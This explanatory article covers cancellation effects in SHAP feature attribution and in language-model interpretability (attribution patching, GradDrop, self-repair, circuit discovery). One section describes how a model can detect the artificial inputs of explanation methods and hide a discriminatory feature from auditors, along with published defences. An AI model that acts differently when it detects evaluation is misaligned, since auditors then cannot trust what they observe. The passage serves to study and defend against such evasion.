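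The general proof also splits the score into two parts. One averages the value function over sets that include feature $i$, and the other over sets that leave it out. The second part never depends on $x_i$, so if the score is zero everywhere, the first part can't depend on $x_i$ either. The proof must still show that $f$ itself doesn't depend on $x_i$. The first part contains $f$ with a weight of $1/d$, and its other terms are averages of $f$ with positive weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that these averages can never completely remove a dependence on $x_i$. This is harder to prove when features are correlated, because the order in which features are averaged over can change the result. They handle this case with Lie theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with operations whose order matters.

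If the features are independent, there is a more direct way to see why cancellation cannot cover the whole extended support. The main effects and interactions are then uncorrelated, so the mean square of the SHAP value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i^2] = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\operatorname{Var}(m_S)}{|S|^2},$$

where the sum runs over every component $m_S$ that involves feature $i$. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if all these components are zero. Cancellation can therefore hide a feature at some points, but not at every combination of feature values.

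### Small scores instead of zeros

Real scores are seldom exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small ones. It applies to a function with outputs between 0 and 1, and to SHAP values computed and averaged under the extended distribution, in which each feature varies as it does in the data but independently of the others. If the mean absolute SHAP value of feature $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$, some function $g$ that does not use feature $i$ satisfies

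$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - g)^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the average is again over the extended distribution. The best such $g$ is the model's prediction averaged over all values of feature $i$.

The bound is loose. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$. This threshold is 0.0025 for 10 features and about 0.00004 for the 79 features of the mortality study described earlier.

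Much of the bound's looseness comes from using the mean absolute value. The proof first shows that the mean squared error is at most $d^2$ times the mean square of the SHAP values, and then replaces each squared score with its absolute value, which is larger. Suppose one of a model's 10 features has a score of 0.001 or $-0.001$ everywhere. We can conclude from the mean absolute value only that the root mean squared error of dropping it is below 0.32. Using the root mean square of the scores lowers that limit to 0.01. If the model has no interactions among more than three features, the factor multiplying the mean square also falls from $d^2$ to 9.

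There is a similar bound for KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the value function. If the average absolute KernelSHAP value is at most $\varepsilon$, the error is below

$$d^2(\varepsilon + \eta).$$

The extra term $\eta$ is the gap between the average that KernelSHAP gives on the sample and the one it would approach with unlimited data. It shrinks as the sample grows, but the exact rate is unknown. The bound holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates are far from the true SHAP values, because the proof requires only that the estimator give nonnegative weight to every set containing feature $i$ and a weight of $1/d$ to the full set.

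### Shuffling the columns first

An analyst can sample from the extended distribution without knowing its formula. The procedure that Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend is short:

1. Take the data table and randomly permute each column, independently of the other columns.
2. Compute SHAP or KernelSHAP values for the rows of the shuffled table, using that table as the reference as well.
3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

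Shuffling preserves the values in each column but breaks the relationships between columns. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows are corners, where feature 1 has a SHAP value of 2 or $-2$, so its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.5, equal to feature 2's. Shuffling requires no changes to the SHAP software.

Shuffling also makes it safe to drop several features together. In the original data, it can be safe to drop either of two features but not both, as in the earlier model that averages two features that are always equal. But if two features each have SHAP values of exactly zero on the extended support, the remaining features determine the output.

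Bhattacharjee and colleagues intend the procedure to make a common practice sound, and they say that better ways to select features exist.

### The price of unrealistic inputs

A shuffled table contains rows that could never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that a test of pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender would evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children and argues that ordinary SHAP also evaluates impossible combinations. Ordinary SHAP at least starts from real cases and references, but after shuffling even these may be unreal.

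However, a model's behaviour on such inputs may be an accident of training. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on data in which the target depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The forests correctly responded to $x_1$ alone near the data, but farther away they also responded to $x_2$. This happens because a tree bases its prediction for an unusual combination on the training cases that fall in the same leaf, and these may resemble the input in $x_1$ or in $x_2$.

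In a larger simulation, five of ten features had equal effects, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one column worsens the predictions, ranked the correlated pair above the other three for forests and neural networks. The ranking stayed correct for linear models. These experiments did not involve SHAP, but SHAP on shuffled data relies on the same kind of input.

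A high score after shuffling is therefore weak evidence that the feature is needed in practice. Treating it as strong evidence does little harm if an analyst only wants to shorten a list of inputs, because the analyst just keeps a feature that could have been dropped. The mistake is more serious for a scientist who reads the score as a finding about the data.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffling features in a way that preserves the relationships between them. They transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. If an assumption about how the features are related holds, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. The resulting score measures only what a feature adds to the others. If two features are always equal, the prediction errors are zero, so shuffling them changes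 nothing and both features score zero, even if the model depends on them heavily.

Another weakness of the bounds for small scores is that they limit the average error on shuffled rows, where real cases may be rare. In the four-point example, each real point is half as common after shuffling as before, so the error on real data is at most twice the bound. But suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features that always agree, with each answer equally common. The two real combinations make up only one in 524,288 of the shuffled rows, so a function could be badly wrong on every real case and still have a tiny average error on the shuffled rows. The theorem about exact zeros doesn't have this problem, since it covers every combination, however rare.

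### Hiding a feature on purpose

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could also produce misleading zeros deliberately, to get a discriminatory model past an auditor. LIME is another explanation method, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input. LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial inputs that often look different from real cases. A model can therefore discriminate in real cases and base its output on an innocuous feature whenever an input looks artificial.

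Slack and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants, US communities and German loan applicants. The original classifiers decided by race or gender alone. The table shows how often the disguise removed that feature from first place in the SHAP ranking, and how often the disguised classifier made the same decision as the original.

| Data | Removed from first place, one decoy feature | Removed from first place, two decoys | Same decisions as the original |
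|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 85% | not tested | 80% |

Hiding the protected feature worked better against LIME, where a single decoy ranked first in 91% to 100% of cases and the decisions never changed. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so some credit tended to remain with the protected feature. Hiding it completely from SHAP required a very accurate way of recognising artificial inputs. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the defendants with the original code and obtained nearly identical results.

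This kind of masking can happen without effects of opposite sign. In the ring example, the function's behaviour off the data offsets its behaviour on the data. A disguised classifier doesn't use race off the data, which dilutes the effect of race rather than cancelling it.

For the same reason, shuffling the columns is a poor defence. Suppose a disguised model returns 0 or 1 and classifies only one shuffled row in a thousand as real. Race can then affect at most two in a thousand of the comparisons used to compute the scores, so its mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most 0.002, even if race determines the output for every real case. Race's SHAP value can't be zero at every combination of feature values, but an auditor who looks only at the average would probably miss its effect.

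The published defences keep the artificial inputs close to the data. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) replaces the usual sampling in LIME and SHAP with generators that imitate real cases, which makes it harder for a model to distinguish artificial inputs from real ones. The title refers to the Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare the model's output for each artificial input with its outputs for the most similar real cases. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model treats the two kinds of input differently. Their method discards the suspicious inputs and generates new ones. On the same three data sets, it detected every disguise without a false alarm, and race became visible again in the explanations for the defendants. Any detection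 threshold between 0 and 0.12 worked for SHAP, but only those between 0.11 and 0.12 worked for LIME, so an auditor choosing one in advance could easily miss the range for LIME.

Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME and SHAP scores together. The combined score still revealed race at levels of disguise that already affected SHAP alone. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they tested the combined score only against disguises designed for LIME or SHAP separately. Cancellation can also still hide a feature, because the combined score is zero whenever either score is zero.

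## How can cancelling paths hide a component inside a language model?

Cancellation is also a problem for researchers trying to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. One part can influence the output along several paths, and those paths can push it in opposite directions.

The philosopher Germund Hesslow described the standard example of cancelling effects in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a dangerous clotting of the blood. Pregnancy can cause it too, and the pills prevent pregnancy. Suppose, with invented figures, that among 10,000 women the pills cause five cases through their effect on the blood and prevent five by preventing pregnancies. Women who take the pills would get thrombosis as often as women who don't. The pills have a direct effect of five more cases, an indirect effect (through pregnancy) of five fewer, and a total effect of zero. For a woman who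 could not become pregnant, only the direct effect remains.

### Measuring the effect of one component

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) apply the same terms to language models. Most of these models are transformers, which process text in layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which process information at a single token. After the last layer, the model converts the list into logits, one score for each possible next token.

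A head or neuron changes the logits directly through what it adds to the residual stream. It also changes them indirectly, because later layers take the stream as input and adjust what they add. A component's direct effect is the change in the model's output when all later components keep their original outputs. Its total effect is the change when later components respond to the altered stream.

Activation patching measures the total effect. It needs two prompts, such as one that asks for the country of Barcelona and one that asks for the country of Beijing. The researcher runs the model on the Barcelona prompt but gives one component $n$ the activation it had on the Beijing prompt. With $L$ for a measure of the output, such as the negative log probability of "Spain", the effect is

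$$I(n) = L\bigl(x^{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})\bigr) - L\bigl(x^{\text{clean}}\bigr).$$

Every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons in a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token as a separate component. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a slope:

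$$\hat I(n) = \bigl(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x^{\text{clean}})}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. Researchers can then run activation patching on the components with the largest estimates. This reveals which of those estimates are too large, but a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero is never selected for patching.

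### A small error in one path

Kramár and colleagues found that two common causes of such misses are saturation, where the slope is flat at the actual activation, and cancellation between direct and indirect effects.

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of $-0.95$, so that its total effect is 0.05. Attribution patching gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 5%, because the later layers are not quite linear. The estimate is then

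$$1.00 - 1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0025,$$

a twentieth of the true total. Cancellation magnifies a relative error in one path by the size of that path compared with the total. Here the factor is $0.95/0.05 = 19$, which turns an error of 5% into one of 95%. Had the error gone the other way, the estimate would have been 0.0975, almost double the true total, and the component would have moved up the list instead of dropping out of sight.

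In this example, the estimate is far below the total effect, and the total effect is itself small compared with the effects of the two paths that produce it. A more accurate estimate would fix only the first problem.

### GradDrop

The remedy of Kramár and colleagues, GradDrop, interrupts one path at a time:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, as for ordinary attribution patching.
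2. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its output to zero during the backward pass. This is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its original value.
3. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every component with the altered gradient.
4. Repeat for each of the model's $L$ layers.
5. For each component, add up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divide by $L - 1$.

The divisor is $L - 1$ because interrupting a component's own layer makes its estimate zero. Suppose the component in the example is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model, and its indirect effect runs entirely through layer 8.

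| Interrupted layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| Each of the other ten | 0.0025 |

The absolute values add up to 1.025, and dividing by 11 gives 0.093. That is 37 times the original estimate, enough to move the component well up the ranking. But it is also nearly twice the true effect of 0.05, so GradDrop is useful for choosing which components to verify, not as a better measurement of their effects. A component with a direct effect of 0.05 and no indirect effect would keep its estimate of 0.05.

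The result would be the same if the indirect effect were split equally among the nine later layers, because the nine partial interruptions add up to the same total. But GradDrop cannot separate effects that cancel within one layer. If a component raises the output through one neuron in layer 8 and lowers it equally through another, interrupting layer 8 removes both effects, and the estimate stays near zero.

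To check whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues took the worst-missed neurons that GradDrop had recovered and divided each one's direct effect by its total effect. In a model with 12 billion parameters, on the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two imply cancellation ratios of about 0.9 and 0.96 between the direct and indirect effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect paths. This is good evidence that cancellation occurs in a real model, but three neurons on one pair of prompts can't establish how common it is.

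GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs of prompts. It helps less over many pairs, because a component's paths that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. For attention heads, most of the improvement came from Kramár and colleagues' separate correction for saturation.

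### Correcting the slope with the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat the error of attribution patching more generally. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the true effect is

$$I = \hat I + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the slope itself changes. The middle term is the main part of the error, and software can compute it without writing out the whole of $H$.

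In the example, suppose the component's activation $a$ goes from 0 to 1. The direct path contributes $a$, and the indirect path contributes $-0.9975a + 0.0475a^2$. The slope at $a = 0$ gives the earlier estimate of 0.0025. Adding the curvature term, 0.0475, gives a corrected estimate of exactly 0.05.

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag estimates that need correcting. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

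$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat I|}.$$

A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The component in the example scores $0.0475/0.0025 = 19$. Cancellation raises the score by shrinking the denominator, but the score can also be high because a component has very little effect. If the estimate is zero, the score is undefined, and Zhang and Wang advise looking at the absolute size of the possible error instead.

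The reliability score responds to curvature, so it can miss cancellation between paths. If the indirect path contributed exactly $-0.95a$, the curvature and the reliability score would both be zero, and attribution patching would correctly return 0.05. The two large paths would still cancel as much as before.

In a test on a 410-million-parameter model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to recheck than for rejecting them.

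The correction takes about three times as much compute as attribution patching. When the change in activation is large, the curvature at the starting point can differ from the curvature further along, so Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one. With $K$ steps, the bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/K^2$. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the indirect-object task, the model is given a text in which Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and it must predict "Mary".

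| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error in the last row, where the activations changed too much for a single step. In broader tests, it lowered the typical error by 72–90% for attention heads, by 56–67% for neurons patched before their nonlinearity, and by only 2–7% for neurons patched after it.

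One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching understated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang do not report the head's direct and indirect effects, so cancellation is only one possible explanation.

They also report a smaller error than a reimplementation of the method that includes GradDrop. But they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and say it needs only one pass. Kramár and colleagues instead block the gradient through each layer in turn, using one pass per layer, so the comparison provides little evidence about GradDrop itself.

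### Correcting with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposed estimating attribution patching's error from a sample of components. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. The method therefore runs activation patching on a few components from all levels of the ranking and adds their median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

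With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error for neurons in Gemma 2 9B by 17–26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. The method can also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. These corrections reduced the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75–79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task.

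Neither version tests for cancellation, and both are likely to miss a cancelled component. An estimate of 0.0025 is too small for the component to be selected for exact measurement, so it would be measured only if it fell in the initial sample. If the sample takes 64 of a layer's 14,336 neurons, the probability of that is below half a percent. Otherwise, the median correction would shift the component's estimate by the same amount as the others, which cannot restore its place in the ranking. The version that learns across prompts has the same weakness because it also takes its exact measurements from the components with the largest estimates.

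For the component with paths of 1.00 and $-0.95$, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Score | Computation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.05 | One run per component | None; measures the total effect |
| Attribution patching | 0.0025 | One backward pass | Cost |
| GradDrop | 0.093 | One backward pass per layer | Cancellation between paths |
| Curvature correction | 0.05 | About three times attribution patching | Approximation error |
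| A few exact measurements | 0.05 if measured; otherwise 0.0025 plus a shared correction | 256 runs per layer in the main tests | Approximation error |

### When exact removal shows little effect

Even with a perfect correction, a component that contributes 1.00 directly would still score only 0.05. Researchers met the same problem when they removed components altogether (ablation), because later components often made up for the loss. This is called self-repair.

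The earliest known case is the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally gives the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the competing name's. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28.

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements. They had expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect, since removal might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal, and late layers of neurons that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

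Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Part of this comes from normalization rather than from other heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head had a direct effect of 0.5, and the scaling rises by 2%. The logit becomes $1.02 \times 14.5 = 14.79$, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the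 figure is only a rough guide.

### Counterweights and backups

Rushing and Nanda describe another mechanism, simple cancellation. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally lower the logits of names account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed.

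A backup component contributes nothing while the main component is active and takes over when that component is gone, so the intact model has no opposing effects to cancel. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when each is judged only by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone from the intact model. They tried to find the eight documented backups of the name movers with a score that includes GradDrop, which ranked a backup above another head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers raised this to 94.1%.

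Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup is usually a counterweight. A removal gives only one data point, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. They therefore changed the signal gradually. Their models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. With the signal of these core neurons set to a level $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to $-1$ (reversed), the contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

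$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the component opposes the core neurons, and opposes them less as their signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted the contributions at levels in between.

These measurements are better evidence about the mechanism than removals alone, and they make it plausible that much self-repair is cancellation already present in the intact model. They do not show that dormant backups are rare. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and chose components that each promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes, and the other three remain unexplained.

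### Is a fully compensated component important?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant or "important yet compensated for".

One view is that a component whose paths cancel is irrelevant, because removing it doesn't change the output. Someone who wants a smaller model can delete it. Kramár and colleagues lean towards this view when they question whether researchers need to find components with a high direct effect and a low total effect. They point out that direct effects are easy to compute without patching, but that measuring them misses every component that affects the output only through other components.

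The other answer is that the component is important because it helps produce the output in the intact model. An account of how GPT-2 finds the name "Mary" would be wrong if it left out the name movers. The compensation may also fail on other inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the effect that had been removed.

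Removing components together helps distinguish a counterweight from a backup. Suppose a main component adds 1 to a logit. A perfect counterweight subtracts whatever the main component adds, while a perfect backup adds 1 only if the main component adds nothing.

| Removed | Logit with a counterweight | Logit with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Main component | 0 | 1 |
| Counterweight or backup | 1 | 1 |
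| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing the main component alone changes nothing in either column. With a backup, however, the two components together are responsible for the whole logit, so calling both irrelevant would leave the output unexplained. The logical definition of relevance discussed earlier counts both as relevant, because changing them together alters the result. GPT-2 comes close to this case, since removing the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each individually does in total.

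If the counterweight cancels the main component exactly, the pair contributes nothing, and deleting both is harmless. The main component matters only if something disables the counterweight, just as Hesslow's pills have only their direct effect on a woman who cannot become pregnant. It is then fair to call the main component irrelevant to this output, though it could matter if the rest of the model changed.

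Perfect compensation seems uncommon. Rushing and Nanda found that, across ordinary text, removing a self-repaired head usually still had a small but noticeable effect. They expect most important components to remain visible, because a few have effects so much larger than the rest that even a large proportional reduction would not hide them. The components most likely to be missed are those near the cut-off, where uneven self-repair can affect which ones a researcher keeps.

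## What is lost when scores are summed over tokens and prompts?

A component can also look irrelevant when researchers combine its scores. The examples in the previous section mostly concerned a single prompt, but a task such as naming the indirect object can be worded in many ways, and each prompt contains a dozen or more tokens. To rank a model's components for a whole task, researchers usually add up each component's scores over tokens and then over prompts, and positive and negative scores can cancel in either sum.

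### From scores to a circuit

Researchers use these rankings mainly for circuit discovery, the search for a small set of a model's connections that carries out one task. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and layers of neurons. A connection links two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Researchers score every connection, keep some, and replace the activations passing through the rest with activations from another prompt. If the model behaves as before, the kept connections form a circuit for the task.

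The scores often come from attribution patching, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) adapted from components to connections. This version, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in the earlier node's output by the gradient at the later node's input. On the indirect-object task, only six connections outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below $-0.25$, so a large score was good evidence that a connection belonged to the circuit. A small score is harder to interpret because it is a sum over tokens and prompts, and large positive and negative effects may have canceled.

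Let $g_t(x)$ be a connection's score at position $t$ of prompt $x$. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes the usual procedure, the final score adds up the positions and averages over the $N$ prompts:

$$\text{score} = \frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_{t} g_t(x).$$

The simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the connections with the highest scores. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), this often leaves nodes with nothing leading into or out of them. The paper's alternative is to start at the output and work backwards, repeatedly adding the highest-ranked connection that leads into a node already in the circuit. An earlier node joins the circuit only through one of its outgoing connections, so if one of those wrongly scores near zero, the connections leading into that node can be left out too.

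### How the strongest connection can come last

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways that summing scores over positions can distort the ranking. Invented scores for four connections on one prompt illustrate both.

| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
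|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −60 | −35 | 0 | 5 | 195 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

Connection A has the strongest effect at any single position, but its sum is the smallest of the four. Its cancellation ratio is $1 - 5/195$, or 0.97.

Connections B and C show the other distortion, which doesn't involve opposite signs. B outranks C because B has a moderate effect at every position, even though C's effect at position 2 is three times as large as B's at any position. Taking absolute values moves A to the top but leaves B above C.

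The sum correctly estimates that replacing A's activations at all four positions at once would change little. This suits an ordinary circuit, where a connection is kept or dropped at every position together. But A has large effects at three positions, and an account of how the model processes the prompt would be incomplete without them. If a researcher could decide about each position separately, dropping A at position 1 alone would be a serious mistake.

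### How much cancels between positions?

To measure how cancellation affects real rankings, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by two different totals of their scores. The first total sums absolute scores over all positions and prompts. The second sums signed scores over the positions in each prompt, takes the absolute value, and then sums over prompts. The two totals are equal for any connection whose scores all have the same sign within each prompt, so the rankings can differ only because of cancellation between positions.

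As a control, they also compared rankings made by one method on three different subsets of the data.

| Connections compared | Changed by cancellation | Changed by new data | Rank correlation, cancellation | Rank correlation, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |

Cancellation therefore replaced about one in six of the connections in the top 1%, over four times as many as changing the data did. The rankings disagreed most at the top, the part that matters most for a small circuit. The second distortion was about equally large. When Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by their strongest position instead of by the sum of absolute scores, 17.5% of the top 1% differed.

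In a later study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) seem to find much less cancellation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a sequence. After A B C D and some other tokens, they saw A B C again and had to predict D. The researchers scored each connection at each position, then compared the signed sums of these scores with the sums of their absolute values. The signed sums were 87–93% as large as the absolute sums, so only 7–13% cancelled.

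Both results can be right, because they measure different things. A modest overall loss can come with large changes in rank if some connections lose much more than others. Suppose ten connections each have a gross total of 100. If nine have no cancellation and the tenth has $+50$ at one position and $-50$ at another, only 10% of the combined total cancels, but the tenth connection falls from joint first to last. If each of the ten loses 10% instead, the combined loss is the same and the ranking does not change.

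The copying task also leaves less room for cancellation. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each prompt with a corrupted version that was identical up to the repeated sequence, so every earlier position scored exactly zero and only five positions could contribute. The position where the model makes its prediction accounted for 64–74% of the absolute total. If one position accounts for 70% of a connection's absolute total, the magnitude of the net score is at least 40% of that total, even if every other position has the opposite sign. On the indirect-object task, by contrast, researchers have identified five positions with distinct roles, including both names, the repeated name and the end of the prompt.

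The two papers also sum scores in a different order. Haklay and colleagues took absolute values within each prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues had one score per connection and position for each run, so any effects that cancelled between prompts were gone before they measured the loss. Because the models and scoring formulas also differed, comparing the papers does not establish how much each difference contributes.

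A change in the ranking does not necessarily make a circuit worse. Bayat Makou and colleagues' main finding is that circuits with different connections often perform the same computation. They ran the search separately on rare and common tokens and obtained different circuits. But in models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of these circuits alone recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The 17.1% is good evidence that cancellation affects which connections a researcher selects, but only a test of the resulting circuits can show whether it makes the selection worse.

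### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues ran such a test with position-aware edge attribution patching, which scores every position separately. Ordinary edge attribution patching only covers connections within one position, but attention heads also carry information between positions. A head compares the query at its own position with the key at each earlier position, which determines how much it attends to that position, and then reads a value from there. The new method replaces one query, key or value with its counterpart from the other prompt, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. It then builds the circuit backwards from the last position, using the absolute values of the scores.

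They first tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 41. They judged a circuit by how often it predicted the same next token as the full model. Position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

Part of this saving is unrelated to cancellation. If an ordinary circuit includes a connection, it must include it at every position, even if the connection matters at only one, and every copy counts towards the circuit's size. A position-aware circuit can leave out the copies that don't matter. The comparison does not separate this benefit from that of recovering connections whose effects had cancelled.

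The prompts about years all have the same length, so position 7 plays the same role in each. For prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, such as "first name" or "place", and treat each span as one position. A language model can propose the spans and apply them to each prompt. On the indirect-object task and a test of gender bias, circuits based on spans again became faithful at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits, in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B.

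Signed scores can still cancel within a span, because the method adds them there. On the prompts about years, one automatic division put all four digits of the starting year into a single span, while the human division separated the first two digits from the last two. Small circuits were less faithful with the coarser division. Cancellation within the span could be a reason, though including unnecessary connections would have a similar effect. When Haklay and colleagues also told the language model which tokens had large gradient scores, it separated the digits as the human had, and the difference in faithfulness largely disappeared.

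### Cancellation between prompts

After scoring the spans, Haklay and colleagues average the signed scores over prompts, so a connection that helps in half of the prompts and hurts equally in the other half still scores zero. Their method removes most of the cancellation between positions but none of the cancellation between prompts.

Kramár and colleagues examined this second kind for individual components, using 120 pairs of indirect-object prompts made by filling a template with different combinations of six names. They calculated each component's cancellation ratio from its true effects on the pairs. They plotted the ratios for models of several sizes and for components at different levels of gross effect, and concluded that effects frequently cancel across prompts. They did not measure how many important components researchers would miss by using a signed average.

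Their response was to take absolute values before averaging, even though they define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. By that definition, a component whose effects cancel perfectly contributes nothing. The reason for the apparent mismatch is that attribution patching is only a screening step, and cancellation between prompts magnifies its errors just as cancellation between paths does. Suppose a component's true effect is $+1.00$ on half of the prompts and $-0.90$ on the other half, which gives an average of 0.05. If attribution patching understates the positive effects by 5%, the signed average of its estimates is

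$$\tfrac12(0.95 - 0.90) = 0.025,$$

half of the true value. The average of the absolute estimates is 0.925, which all but guarantees that the component will be among those that the researcher goes on to test exactly.

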